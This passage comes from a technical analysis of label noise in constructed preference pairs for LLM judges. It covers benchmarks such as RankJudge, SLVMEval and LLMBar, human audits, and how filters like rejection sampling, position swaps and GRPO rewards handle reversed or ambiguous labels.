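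where L is the chance for a very weak model, U the chance for an arbitrarily strong one, b the question's difficulty and k the steepness of the curve. They fit the curve twice to each question. With U = 1, stronger models agree with the label more and more often, as they should on a hard question with a correct label. With U = 0, stronger models agree less and less often. If the second curve fits better, they flag the label as suspect.

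GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models, classified 95% of the 200 most suspect labels as wrong. This estimate of precision leaves out questions that GPT-5.4 classified as subjective. Across all 874 flagged questions, 81% were either mislabeled or subjective.

One of the benchmarks, RM-Bench, contains pairs much like those in *RankJudge*. GPT-4o writes a good answer, and factual errors are injected into a second version. People had verified these pairs, but Land and Bikel's method still flagged 13% of the chat pairs at normal difficulty and 32% of the hard ones. The hard pairs match a short correct answer with a detailed flawed one, and in some of them the short answer's lack of detail may matter more than the injected error.

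The same analysis would need only RankJudge's existing results from 21 judges, but it would be less precise with so few. In Land and Bikel's tests, precision among the 100 most suspect labels fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 85% with 15. The method can also mistake a hard pair for a mislabeled one if weak judges guess at random while strong judges all make the same plausible error. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using it to choose which labels people should review, not to change labels automatically.

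### Training on hard and easy pairs

RankJudge also tested whether the hardest pairs make poor training data. The 583 unaudited pairs were split into the hardest 20%, the next 20% and the easiest 60%. Three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, were each fine-tuned on 100 pairs from a different band, with identical settings. The models learned to output the three-part label without written reasoning, and were tested on the pairs that the audit had found clean.

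Scores rose as the training pairs became easier, and the model trained on the easiest band scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest. The developers think this supports the audit's finding that the hardest pairs have the noisiest labels. With one model per band and about 100 test pairs, the exact ratio is uncertain, but a twofold difference is unlikely to be pure chance.

Wrong labels could produce such a result. If the audit sample was random, about 24 of its 120 pairs came from the hardest fifth. Up to 17 of those could be the flagged ones, so the noise rate in that band could be as high as 70%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a similar rate in part of a coding benchmark that people had already screened once. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4%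 of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

Difficulty alone could also explain the result, because a 4B model may learn little from pairs that are too hard for it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained chat models with DPO and ranked preference pairs by how poorly other, similar models predicted the labels. Leaving out the hardest 40% or 50% improved all four models they tested. To test whether wrong labels caused the harm, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. This did not remove the harm, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

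That conclusion is too strong. If 30% of the hard pairs had wrong labels, reversing every label in the group would leave 70% wrong. Reversal helps only if more than half the labels are wrong, and it never helps with ambiguous pairs. The experiment shows that most of the hard pairs were not reversed, but the group could still contain a lot of noise.

Another result from Gao and colleagues is stronger evidence for the difficulty explanation. A 3B model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and a 14B model on the easiest 81%. If the hardest pairs were harmful only because of wrong labels, a larger model should not benefit from including more of them, unless it also tolerates noise better.

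Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used supervised fine-tuning, as RankJudge's developers did. They used the results of thousands of models to divide six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, then trained on one level and tested on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels and sometimes made the model worse at distant ones. RankJudge's test pairs came from the whole range of difficulty, so most were closer to the easiest band than to the hardest. This evidence also has label noise, since Land and Bikel trace some wrong labels in other benchmarks to GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, two of the six that Kordi and colleagues used.

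Hard pairs might still be useful with a different training method. Instead of discarding them, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes training the model to imitate the chosen answer, and using DPO only for easy pairs. A gain from this method would not show that the labels are right, because imitating either answer does little harm when the two are about equally good.

The bands probably contained different flaws, which is a simpler explanation than either noise or difficulty. Of the 34 pairs in the hardest 5% that the developers removed, 23 involved a missing request for clarification. None involved a fabricated answer or an unnecessary refusal, although those two flaws make up more than a third of all the pairs. If the hardest 20% was similarly skewed, the model trained on it had few examples of flaws that were common in the test. It could have scored badly even if every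 label was correct and every pair was within its ability.

### A control that would separate the explanations

For this experiment, several people would judge pairs from the hardest band without seeing the intended labels or the judges' verdicts, and the developers would keep only the pairs whose labels these people confirmed. They would then train one model on the confirmed hard pairs, one on unchecked hard pairs and one on confirmed easy pairs, keeping the number of pairs and the mix of flaws the same. If the confirmed hard pairs worked as well as the easy ones, wrong labels would explain the original result. If they worked no better than the unchecked hard pairs, the explanation would be difficulty. A result in between would show how much each contributes.

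A second comparison would start from confirmed easy pairs and corrupt their labels at the error rate the human audit found in the hard band. The corruption should copy the real errors, because randomly flipping the winner would be a poor substitute if most of them concern the flaw's type or its presence. Scoring the winner, round and type separately would also show whether the hard band damages a judge's preferences or only its ability to name flaws.

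The hardest fifth of the 703 pairs contains only about 141. If the noise rate there is near 70%, about 40 would pass the human check. The developers would have to generate several times as many pairs to fill a training group of 100, and even more to match the mix of flaws, because refusals and fabrications are rare among hard pairs.

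## Human checks of deliberately damaged videos and answers

In RankJudge's audit, one person checked each pair for its planned flaw. *SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) had five people check each pair, and its flaws were in long videos instead of conversations. The benchmark tests automatic systems that grade videos made from a text prompt. Each pair holds a real video, about 19 minutes long on average, and a copy with a few damaged clips, and the label marks the original as better.

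### Five viewers and a veto

Crowd workers in Japan first chose the better video without knowing the label. They then saw the intended answer, moved to the damaged section and rated the damage. They gave an A if the damage clearly succeeded in every selected clip, a B if it was weak or succeeded in only some clips, and a C if it failed in all of them.

Matsuda and colleagues kept a pair only if nobody answered C and more workers answered A than B.

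| Type of damage | Candidate pairs | Discarded: at least one C | Discarded: no C, but A did not outnumber B | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics (lower contrast) | 446 | 92 | 72 | 282 | 63.3% |
| Technical quality (lower resolution) | 446 | 243 | 72 | 131 | 29.4% |
| Appearance style (painting or sketch filter) | 446 | 112 | 22 | 312 | 70.0% |
| Background consistency (replaced backgrounds) | 446 | 75 | 17 | 354 | 79.4% |
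| Temporal flow (clips moved) | 444 | 115 | 44 | 285 | 64.2% |
| Comprehensiveness (clips removed) | 430 | 83 | 112 | 235 | 54.7% |
| Object integrity (objects erased) | 375 | 96 | 179 | 100 | 26.7% |
| Spatial relationship (left and right flipped) | 435 | 120 | 79 | 236 | 54.3% |
| Dynamics degree (motion frozen) | 444 | 89 | 22 | 333 | 75.0% |
| Color (objects recolored) | 327 | 56 | 67 | 204 | 62.4% |
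| Total | 4,239 | 1,081 | 686 | 2,472 | 58.3% |

Discarded pairs are rarely reversed, because a reversal would require damage that improves the video, as lower contrast might in a harshly lit scene. A pair is ambiguous if the damage failed in every clip, since the copy is then practically the same as the original. If the damage was weak or partial, the copy is still worse and the label is right. All five workers saw at least some damage in the 686 discarded pairs without a C, so these pairs, 39% of the 1,767 discarded, probably have correct labels.

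Many of the other 1,081 pairs may also be sound, because a single C was enough to remove a pair. If each of the five workers wrongly answered C on 5.7% of sound pairs, this rule would remove 1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵, or about 25%, of them, which is roughly the share it removed overall. But careless answers can't explain all the removals, because the share of pairs with a C ranged from 17% for background consistency to 54% for technical quality.

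The workers' first choices, made before they saw the label, are closer to an ordinary audit. On the pairs that survived the filter, they picked the original 84.7% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the type of damage. All five workers confirmed at least some damage in these pairs, so most of the disagreement with the label is probably human error. These rates therefore suggest roughly how accurate the annotators were, but only on pairs selected because the damage was clear.

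A machine check could have been badly misleading. GPT-5 picked the original in only 35.3% of the frozen-motion pairs, while people picked it in 95.9%. GPT-5 received one still frame per scene, so it could not see the motion directly.

Matsuda and colleagues suggest that human filtering may be unnecessary for these types of damage, because the grading systems' accuracies before and after filtering were strongly correlated. This is good evidence that the filter hardly affects comparisons between systems, but weak evidence that the unfiltered labels are right. If a share t of the pairs is ambiguous, a system with accuracy q on the clear pairs scores

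(1 − t)·q + t/2

overall. With t = 40%, a system with 90% accuracy drops to 74%, and one with 60% drops to 56%. The scores before and after filtering still lie on a straight line, so they correlate perfectly. A reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs would nevertheless learn from 40% of labels that express no real preference.

### Planted errors in text answers

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, damaged text answers to test whether user feedback helps a model repair them. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each, with as few changes as possible. They used four types of error:

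- Causality inversion swaps cause and effect, for example by claiming that higher interest rates caused the inflation they were meant to fight.
- Crucial omission deletes a necessary detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive users.
- Entity swap replaces a name, number or software library with a related but wrong one.
- Logic reversal flips a condition, so that an installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator.

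Two in-house annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, checked 96 damaged answers. They saw the question, both answers and a log of the change, then decided whether the damaged answer would mislead or fail a user.

| Verdict | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Damage succeeded | 59 of 64 (92.2%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) |
| Borderline | 2 (3.1%) | 0 |
| Damage failed | 1 (1.6%) | 13 (40.6%) |
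| Too unfamiliar to judge | 2 (3.1%) | 0 |

The samples are small, but the 95% intervals for the success rate don't overlap. They run from about 83% to 97% on hard prompts and from 42% to 74% on creative writing. The hard prompts are mostly software, math and logic problems, where a reversed condition usually makes the answer wrong. Moving a story's hero from Lisbon to Porto changes the story without making it worse, unless the plot depends on Lisbon. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore left creative writing out of their main results.

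Most of the 13 failures are probably ambiguous pairs, since a small random change rarely improves a story. But the annotators didn't say which answer was better, so the check can't rule out reversed pairs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original and damaged answers, it chose the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. This rate can be higher than the human success rate because a damaged answer may be acceptable but still slightly worse than the original.

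The human check also relies on o3's original answers being correct. If o3 made a mistake in a calculation, the damaged answer is probably wrong too, and the annotators could count the damage as successful even though neither answer is right. A direct comparison might catch this, but when Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried human comparisons of repaired answers on a small scale, the answers were too long and the subjects too varied for people to judge reliably.

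In an earlier check, reported in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), 17 graduate students reviewed errors that GPT-4-Turbo had planted in good answers. They could mark an error as invalid if it wasn't actually there, or as "score invariant" if the change did not deserve a lower score. Both problems can produce an ambiguous pair. A developer can retry an edit that failed, but a harmless edit to a story calls for a different type of damage.

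### Screening and rewriting pairs in LLMBar

LLMBar, the benchmark for judges in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), has 100 natural pairs from existing preference datasets and 319 adversarial pairs. The researchers examined every pair by hand and rewrote some. In an adversarial pair, the rejected answer fails to follow the instruction but often looks better, perhaps because it is more detailed or polished.

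Zeng and colleagues built 134 of the adversarial pairs by searching a dataset for an instruction similar to the original and using a strong answer to it as the rejected answer. The chosen answer came from a weaker model that was given the original instruction. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT's answer to it became the rejected answer. For 47 pairs, they prompted GPT-4 to write a rejected answer that looked correct but wasn't helpful. They constructed the last 46 pairs by hand.

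They then screened the candidates with four ChatGPT-based judges, each of which saw the answers in both orders. They discarded a pair as too easy if most of the eight verdicts matched the intended label. The remaining pairs are difficult, but they are also more likely to be mislabeled, as RankJudge's hardest pairs were. Suppose 10% of candidates have reversed labels, and the screen keeps 90% of those but only 30% of the correctly labeled ones. The share with reversed labels then rises to 25%.

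The manual review that followed was therefore essential. One instruction asked for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The chosen answer was 144, and the rejected one explained the general formula without calculating the result. The correct answer is 96, so a wrong answer was labeled as better than a useful formula. Zeng and colleagues changed the chosen answer to 96, which made the label right.

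Pairs that could not easily be repaired were discarded. One prompt in the natural set called for any yes-or-no question, and the two answers were a question about having lunch and a question about attending a meeting. The original dataset labeled the meeting question as worse, but nothing in the prompt supports that preference.

Zeng and colleagues' description of how they curated LLMBar doesn't include the number of candidates they discarded or rewrote, so it gives no failure rate for the constructions. They note that GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful answers were usually either correct or obviously wrong. The correct answers are failed constructions, while the obviously wrong ones have reliable labels but are too easy for this benchmark.

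To test the finished set, two experts who had not curated it judged each of 80 randomly selected pairs. They agreed on 94% of all pairs, 90% of natural pairs (18 of 20) and 95% of adversarial pairs (57 of 60). The difference between natural and adversarial pairs could easily be due to chance. Under the same assumptions as before, 94% agreement implies that each expert was about 97% accurate. Like HelpSteer3's high agreement, this figure comes from a set that had already been cleaned, so it doesn't measure how many candidates had wrong labels.

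### A fault that survived the statistical checks

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case in which the method of constructing pairs failed on every pair from one model. DeepSeek wrote a faithful and a false answer about each of 500 Turkish text excerpts. GLM, one of three judges, had a selection score of 64% on these pairs, compared with 96% on English ones. The score measures how consistently a judge picks the same answer when the options are relabeled from A and B to 1 and 2.

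The 32-point gap looked like a weakness in Turkish, and an earlier result from only 50 pairs had been similar. GLM scored 100% when Gemini wrote the Turkish pairs, which suggested that DeepSeek's false answers were unusually difficult for GLM. Ballı noticed that those answers averaged about two words, compared with 45 for Gemini's, but took this as a reason a weaker judge would struggle.

Reading 20 of the items revealed the real cause. The program had limited both the judges' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers to five tokens, or word fragments. Five tokens were enough for a verdict of "A" or "B", but they cut the answers off almost immediately. None of the supposedly false answers was usable. Of these, 81.0% began with filler such as "Of course", 12.2% were identical to the faithful answer, and 6.8% were other fragments. The faithful answers were just as short, so the judges often had nothing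 meaningful to compare.

After Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out introductory phrases, 98.8% of the answers meant to be false counted as valid, and GLM scored 100% on a new test of 80 pairs. The audit counted an answer as valid if it was not a copy, filler or a very short fragment. A valid answer could still be true, so the 98.8% does not measure label accuracy.

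Ballı relates the problem to test oracles, the procedures software engineers use to decide whether a program's output is correct. If a script makes the rejected answer by changing a number, comparing it with the original can confirm the change. A freely written false answer has no such fixed relationship to the original. Ballı tested the comparison on 50 sentences, 20 of them deliberately left unchanged, and it identified all 20 without a false alarm.

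This kind of comparison takes little effort and is worth running, but it only confirms that the text was changed. The 13 failed edits to creative writing would have passed it because they did change the text. For freely written answers, it would have caught the 12.2% that were copies, and a length check would have found most of the rest.

For datasets without an automatic check, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for every combination of model, language and prompt template before calculating any results. Developers should also report average length and the shares of copies, filler and fragments. If 10% or more of the items are malformed, they should fix the pipeline or leave that combination out.

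The sample size comes from a short calculation. To have probability C of seeing at least one faulty item when a share p is faulty, a reader needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p).

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item, a reader needs to check 13 items if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. Twenty items are enough to catch a broken pipeline but too few to measure ordinary label noise. If all 20 look sound, the fault rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. These figures hold only if the reader recognizes every fault, which is realistic for a two-word fragment but less so for a subtle error in a proof.

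### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Study | Damage | People who checked | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuda and colleagues | A few clips in a long video | Five crowd workers per pair | No C, and more A than B | 58.3% of 4,239 pairs kept |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | One planted error in a text answer | Two annotators for the whole study | Damaged answer would mislead or fail a user | 92.2% succeeded on hard prompts, 59.4% on creative writing |
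| Zeng and colleagues | Mostly answers that look good but don't follow the instruction | The curators, then two experts on each of 80 pairs | One answer objectively better, after any rewriting | Experts agreed on 94% |
| Ballı | A freely written false answer | One author, reading 20 items | Well-formed false answer | 0% valid before the fix, 98.8% after |

These percentages measure different things. Matsuda and colleagues' 58.3% is the share of pairs with damage clear enough for a benchmark, and many of the other pairs have correct labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 92.2% is the share of damaged answers that were bad enough to cause a problem, whether or not the original was correct. The 94% for LLMBar is agreement between two people after the doubtful pairs were removed.

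Even for the same set of pairs, the pass rate depends on the number of annotators and the rule for combining their answers. Suppose every pair is labeled correctly and each annotator independently has a 95% chance of accepting it. A single annotator would pass 95% of the pairs, and a majority vote of five would pass 99.9%. Requiring all five to accept would pass only 77%.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The damage succeeded in 81% of the 96 text answers, but only because two-thirds of them came from hard prompts. With equal numbers of hard and creative prompts, the same success rates within each type would give 76%. To compare the constructions themselves, researchers would have to run the same blind audit, with ties allowed, on unfiltered pairs of each kind.

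## Self-Taught Evaluator: keeping only judgments that match the label

Checking every constructed pair by hand would cost about as much as labeling it by hand, so some developers use the judge they are training to filter the pairs. In the Self-Taught Evaluator, an early example from 2024, Wang and colleagues at Meta sample up to 15 judgments on each pair, discard those that contradict the constructed label, and train the judge on one of the rest. If every judgment contradicts the label, they discard the pair. This rejection sampling removes few wrongly labeled pairs unless the judge is almost always right.

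### A good answer to a different question

The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues selected 20,582 prompts that a model had classified as reasoning tasks. The open model Mixtral 8x22B wrote an ordinary answer to each, which became the chosen answer. It then wrote a similar instruction and a good answer to it, which became the rejected answer to the original prompt.

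Unlike RLCD, whose negative prompts ask for a bad answer, this method can produce a rejected answer that is fluent and competent, so a judge has to compare it with what the user asked. The method fails when the new instruction is too close to the original. LLMBar, which builds some of its pairs the same way, has examples of both outcomes. GPT-4 changed a question about starting a conversation with a stranger into one about ending it politely, and an answer to that wouldn't help the original user. It also changed a question about why immoral actions cause remorse into one about why unethical behavior causes guilt, and a good answer to that would suit the original question almost as well.

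Zeng and colleagues also tried ChatGPT for this step, and it almost always failed. Their prompt was more demanding because it required the correct answers to the two instructions to look alike, so Mixtral may have failed much less often.

The training example Wang and colleagues print is an ambiguous pair. A user asks for the "difference in percentage" between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give 35% and show the same working, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The sampled judgment gives both full marks for accuracy but prefers the first for its terminology. It marks the second down for labeling its formula "percentage calculation", which it calls correct but less precise.

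The paper reports no human audit of the labels. Two later papers used the same pairs, and neither mentions a human check in its account of the data. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) used 17,588 of the pairs to train a judge called EvalPlanner in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, and Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used about 17,000 in *J1*.

### What 15 attempts do to a reversed pair

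Let q be the probability that a sampled judgment picks the truly better answer. On a reversed pair, a right judgment contradicts the label. The pair is discarded only if all 15 judgments are right, so it survives with probability

1 − q¹⁵.

A reversed pair survives filtering 96% of the time at q = 0.8, 54% at q = 0.95 and 14% at q = 0.99. Correctly labeled pairs almost always survive, because one right judgment in 15 is enough. If 10% of the pairs are reversed before filtering, about 9.7%, 5.6% and 1.5% of the surviving pairs are reversed, respectively.

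The surviving reversed pairs also come with bad reasoning. At q = 0.8, about 12 of the 15 judgments on a reversed pair are right. The filter discards those 12 and keeps one of the three mistaken ones to train the judge.

More attempts make the filter weaker. With a single judgment at q = 0.8, 20% of reversed pairs and 80% of correct ones would survive, and the noise would fall from 10% to 2.7%. Allowing 15 attempts helps keep difficult pairs with correct labels, on which the judge is usually wrong. But those pairs look just like reversed pairs on which the judge is usually right, since in both cases most verdicts contradict the label.

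EvalPlanner's rule is even more lenient. Saha and colleagues sample five evaluation plans per pair and eight judgments per plan, and they drop a pair only if none of its 40 judgments matches the label. At q = 0.95, the rule would keep 87% of reversed pairs.

Wang and colleagues repeat the process over several rounds, using each newly trained judge to sample the next judgments. They expect the training set to grow as the judge improves, because more of its judgments will match the labels. Reversed pairs have the opposite effect. If 10% of the pairs are reversed, improving the judge from q = 0.8 to q = 0.95 would reduce the share of pairs kept from 99.6% to 95.4%. A training set that shrank as the judge improved would therefore be a sign of noisy labels.

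### Requiring a match in both orders

Judges often favor an answer because of its position. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs for testing judges and reward models, the final Self-Taught Evaluator scored 91.1% when the better answer came second and 85.5% when it came first. The strict form of a position-swap check judges each pair once in each order and keeps the pair only if both verdicts match the label.

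The check then keeps a reversed pair only if the judge is wrong twice, which has probability (1 − q)², and keeps a correct pair with probability q². At q = 0.8, it keeps 4% of reversed pairs and 64% of correct ones. If 10% of the pairs were reversed before the check, about 0.7% of those it keeps are reversed.

| Accuracy q | Reversed pairs kept, 15 attempts | Noise left | Reversed pairs kept, both orders | Correct pairs kept, both orders | Noise left |
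|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | more than 99.9% | 10.0% | 16% | 36% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 96% | 9.7% | 4% | 64% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 54% | 5.6% | 0.25% | 90% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.01% | 98% | 0.001% |

The filter also discards 36% of the correct pairs at q = 0.8. In practice these would mostly be the difficult ones, which may be the most useful for training.

The check removes more noise mainly because every judgment has to match, whereas rejection sampling needs only one match. In theory, requiring a majority of the 15 judgments to match would do even better. At q = 0.8, it would keep 0.4% of reversed pairs and 99.6% of correct ones, leaving noise of about 0.05%. These figures are too optimistic because the calculation treats the 15 judgments as independent.

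### When the judge shares the label's mistake

These figures assume that each judgment has the same chance of being right, regardless of the pair or the other judgments on it. Real judges are nearly always right on some pairs and nearly always wrong on others. In the extreme case, a judge with 80% accuracy is always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the rest. Repeated judgments then add no information, so both filters keep 20% of reversed pairs and 80% of correct ones, leaving 2.7% noise. This is more noise than the position-swap check leaves when judgments are independent, but less than rejection sampling leaves.

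Both filters fail when the judge's mistakes match the label errors. In the earlier date question, a judge that also counts 30 days in March will pick the wrong answer every time, whichever answer comes first.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on correctly labeled pairs but only 20% of the time on reversed ones. Its verdicts then match the label 80% of the time in both groups. The position-swap check keeps 64% of each group, so it discards over a third of the data and the noise stays at 10%. If the judge is right only 10% of the time on reversed pairs, the noise rises to 12.3%. Rejection sampling removes almost no pairs in either case.

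In the Self-Taught Evaluator's data, the errors of the answer writer and the judge probably overlap to some extent. Mixtral wrote the answers and also judged them for the first round of training, so it had to detect its own errors. A Llama model judged them in later rounds, and it may make some of the same mistakes as Mixtral.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, before any training as a judge, on pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. It was right on 65.2% of pairs in one order, 65.8% in the other, and 56.5% in both. It was therefore wrong in both orders on 25.5% of pairs, compared with the roughly 12% expected if its errors in the two orders were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human ratings.

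J1's 70B judge shows the same pattern on PPE Correctness, a benchmark whose labels come from checkable tasks such as math and code. It was wrong in both response orders on 16–17% of pairs, compared with the 7.5% expected if errors in the two orders were independent.

If the untrained Llama judge behaved the same way on constructed pairs, the position-swap check would reduce 10% noise to 4.8%, rather than to the 3.0% expected if its errors were independent. This estimate still assumes the judge is no more likely to err on reversed pairs than on correct ones.

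Using different models as judges helps, but their errors are related too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21 it gives about 3.5, which matches their estimate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges is worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and finds that the panel was hardly better than its best member.

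For the untrained Llama judge, the correlation between errors in the two response orders is about 0.6. The datasets differ, but the gap between 0.6 and 0.21 suggests that using a second model is a better check than swapping the order of the responses. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) combines rejection sampling with a position-swap check for a vision judge, but this doesn't remove errors that the judge makes in both orders.

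### What the RewardBench scores can tell

Training on the labels improved the judge, which is indirect evidence of their quality. The Self-Taught Evaluator's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 over five rounds, while the same procedure with human labels from HelpSteer2 peaked at 87.0.

| Training labels | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3-70B) | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
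| Constructed, round 1 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Constructed, round 5 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| Human (HelpSteer2), round 3 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 87.0 |

These scores rule out labels that are mostly wrong, but they aren't enough to determine the noise rate. As with RLCD's reward models, a judge can be more accurate than its training labels, so the same score could come from clean labels with limited information or from noisier labels on more instructive pairs.

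The gain varied by category and was largest on Chat Hard, which takes most of its pairs from LLMBar. In many of those pairs, as in the training pairs, the rejected answer responds to a similar instruction instead of the one given. The reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points, even though all the training prompts were reasoning tasks, and it ended well below the score with human labels. Errors in Mixtral's chosen answers could explain this. The pairs may also teach a judge to check whether an answer addresses the question, but not whether it is correct.

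The safety score rose by 22 points even though no prompts were selected for safety. Much of that gain probably came from better use of what Llama had already learned, which would make the gain a poor measure of label accuracy.

Scores can also change a lot while the constructed labels stay the same. One round of training on the same Mixtral-written pairs gave 83.9 with judgments from Mixtral and 80.0 with judgments from Llama. Judgments from a Llama judge first trained on HelpSteer2 gave 87.0 after one round. A more accurate judge would discard more reversed pairs, but it would also write better reasoning, and these scores don't show how much each effect contributes.

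Mixing constructed and human labels gave no clear pattern either. After one round of training, the judge scored 83.5 with constructed labels alone and 85.6 with human labels alone. A 5:1 mix of constructed to human labels scored 85.8, but a 2:1 mix scored only 83.3. Differences of one or two points between single training runs, including the final lead of 88.3 over 87.0, are therefore weak evidence about the labels.

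Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model directly for a bad answer, which gave a score of 80.7. Altering the instruction gave 83.8 under the same conditions. Their score of 88.3 isn't comparable because it took five rounds. Zeng and colleagues found that some of GPT-4's deliberately bad answers were correct, which adds label noise, and others were so obviously wrong that they teach a judge little. Either problem could lower the score, so it is unclear which method produces noisier labels.

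Gains on other benchmarks were less consistent. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and average accuracy on the HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Saha and colleagues tested a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator that scored 90.0 on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, which has difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, it chose correctly whichever response came first on 48.3% of pairs, compared with 50.3% for Llama-3.1-70B without judge training.

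### The same pairs in J1

J1 trains judges by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Whitehouse and colleagues added about 5,000 math pairs to the WildChat pairs and labeled the math pairs by whether each answer reached the known solution. They describe the judging task as verifiable for both kinds of prompt, but only the math rewards depend on a checked solution. The reward for a WildChat pair depends only on whether the verdict matches the constructed label.

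The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several judgments on the same pair, five in J1's case. Each one earns a reward r of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The method then computes an advantage for each judgment,

A = (r − μ)/(σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

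| Judgments that match the label | Advantage of each matching judgment | Advantage of each contradicting judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | none match | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 of 5 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 of 5 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 of 5 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | none contradict |

If all five judgments contradict the label of a reversed pair, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the pair has no effect on what the judge learns from rewards. If one judgment mistakenly matches the label, it gets an advantage of +2 and the four correct judgments get −0.5 each. Training then reinforces the mistake and suppresses the correct reasoning, whereas rejection sampling would only train the judge to imitate the mistake.

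Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these two cases inactive and active noisy labels. They studied math problems, where a wrong label can be a number the model would never produce. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so it can always produce the verdict that matches a wrong label.

It might seem that GRPO protects a good judge from reversed pairs, since they have no effect when the judge is consistently right. But correct pairs have no effect then either, because all five judgments match. The chance that a group contains both verdicts is

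1 − q⁵ − (1 − q)⁵,

whether the label is right or wrong. That is 67% at q = 0.8 and 23% at q = 0.95. If 10% of all pairs are reversed and the judge is equally accurate on every pair, then 10% of the pairs that affect training are reversed too. EvalPlanner's DPO stage has the same symmetry, because it needs one judgment that matches the label and one that contradicts it.

Ambiguous pairs are a bigger problem. If a judge is equally likely to pick either answer, its five judgments include both verdicts 94% of the time. If 10% of the pairs are ambiguous and the judge is 95% accurate on the rest, the ambiguous pairs make up about 32% of those that affect training. Training on a pair like the one about percentages would keep rewarding the judge for a distinction that doesn't matter.

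Even inactive labels reduce the gains from training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained a 4B model on 800 math problems after replacing some of the solutions with text it was unlikely to produce. Its average on six math benchmarks rose from 24.8 before training to 44.5 with 10% of the labels replaced, but only to 36.1 with 50% replaced. Newer versions of GRPO may not help much with noise. In the math experiments of *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), five of them were not significantly more robust than the original.

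J1's consistency reward gives a judgment 1 only if the judge's verdict agrees with the label in both orders, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each judgment in one order is matched with one in the other, and errors are independent. At q = 0.8, the chance that a judgment on a reversed pair earns a reward then falls from 20% to 4%. Only 18% of groups on reversed pairs produce a training signal, compared with 89% on correctly labeled pairs. The reversed share of pairs that affect training falls from 10% to about 2.3%. As with the position-swap check, the benefit shrinks if the judge makes the same mistake in both orders.

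Whitehouse and colleagues tested this reward on their 8B judge. They trained both versions below on every pair in both orders, and the results are for PPE Correctness.

| Reward | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Correct verdict in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. The consistency reward made the judge less sensitive to order, but the judge also got more pairs wrong in both orders. Its average accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 58.8% to 58.3%. J1's main results for the 8B and 70B Llama judges come from models trained without this reward, so they don't measure how well it protects against reversed pairs.

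## Majority answers against verified answers in training a vision judge (2025)

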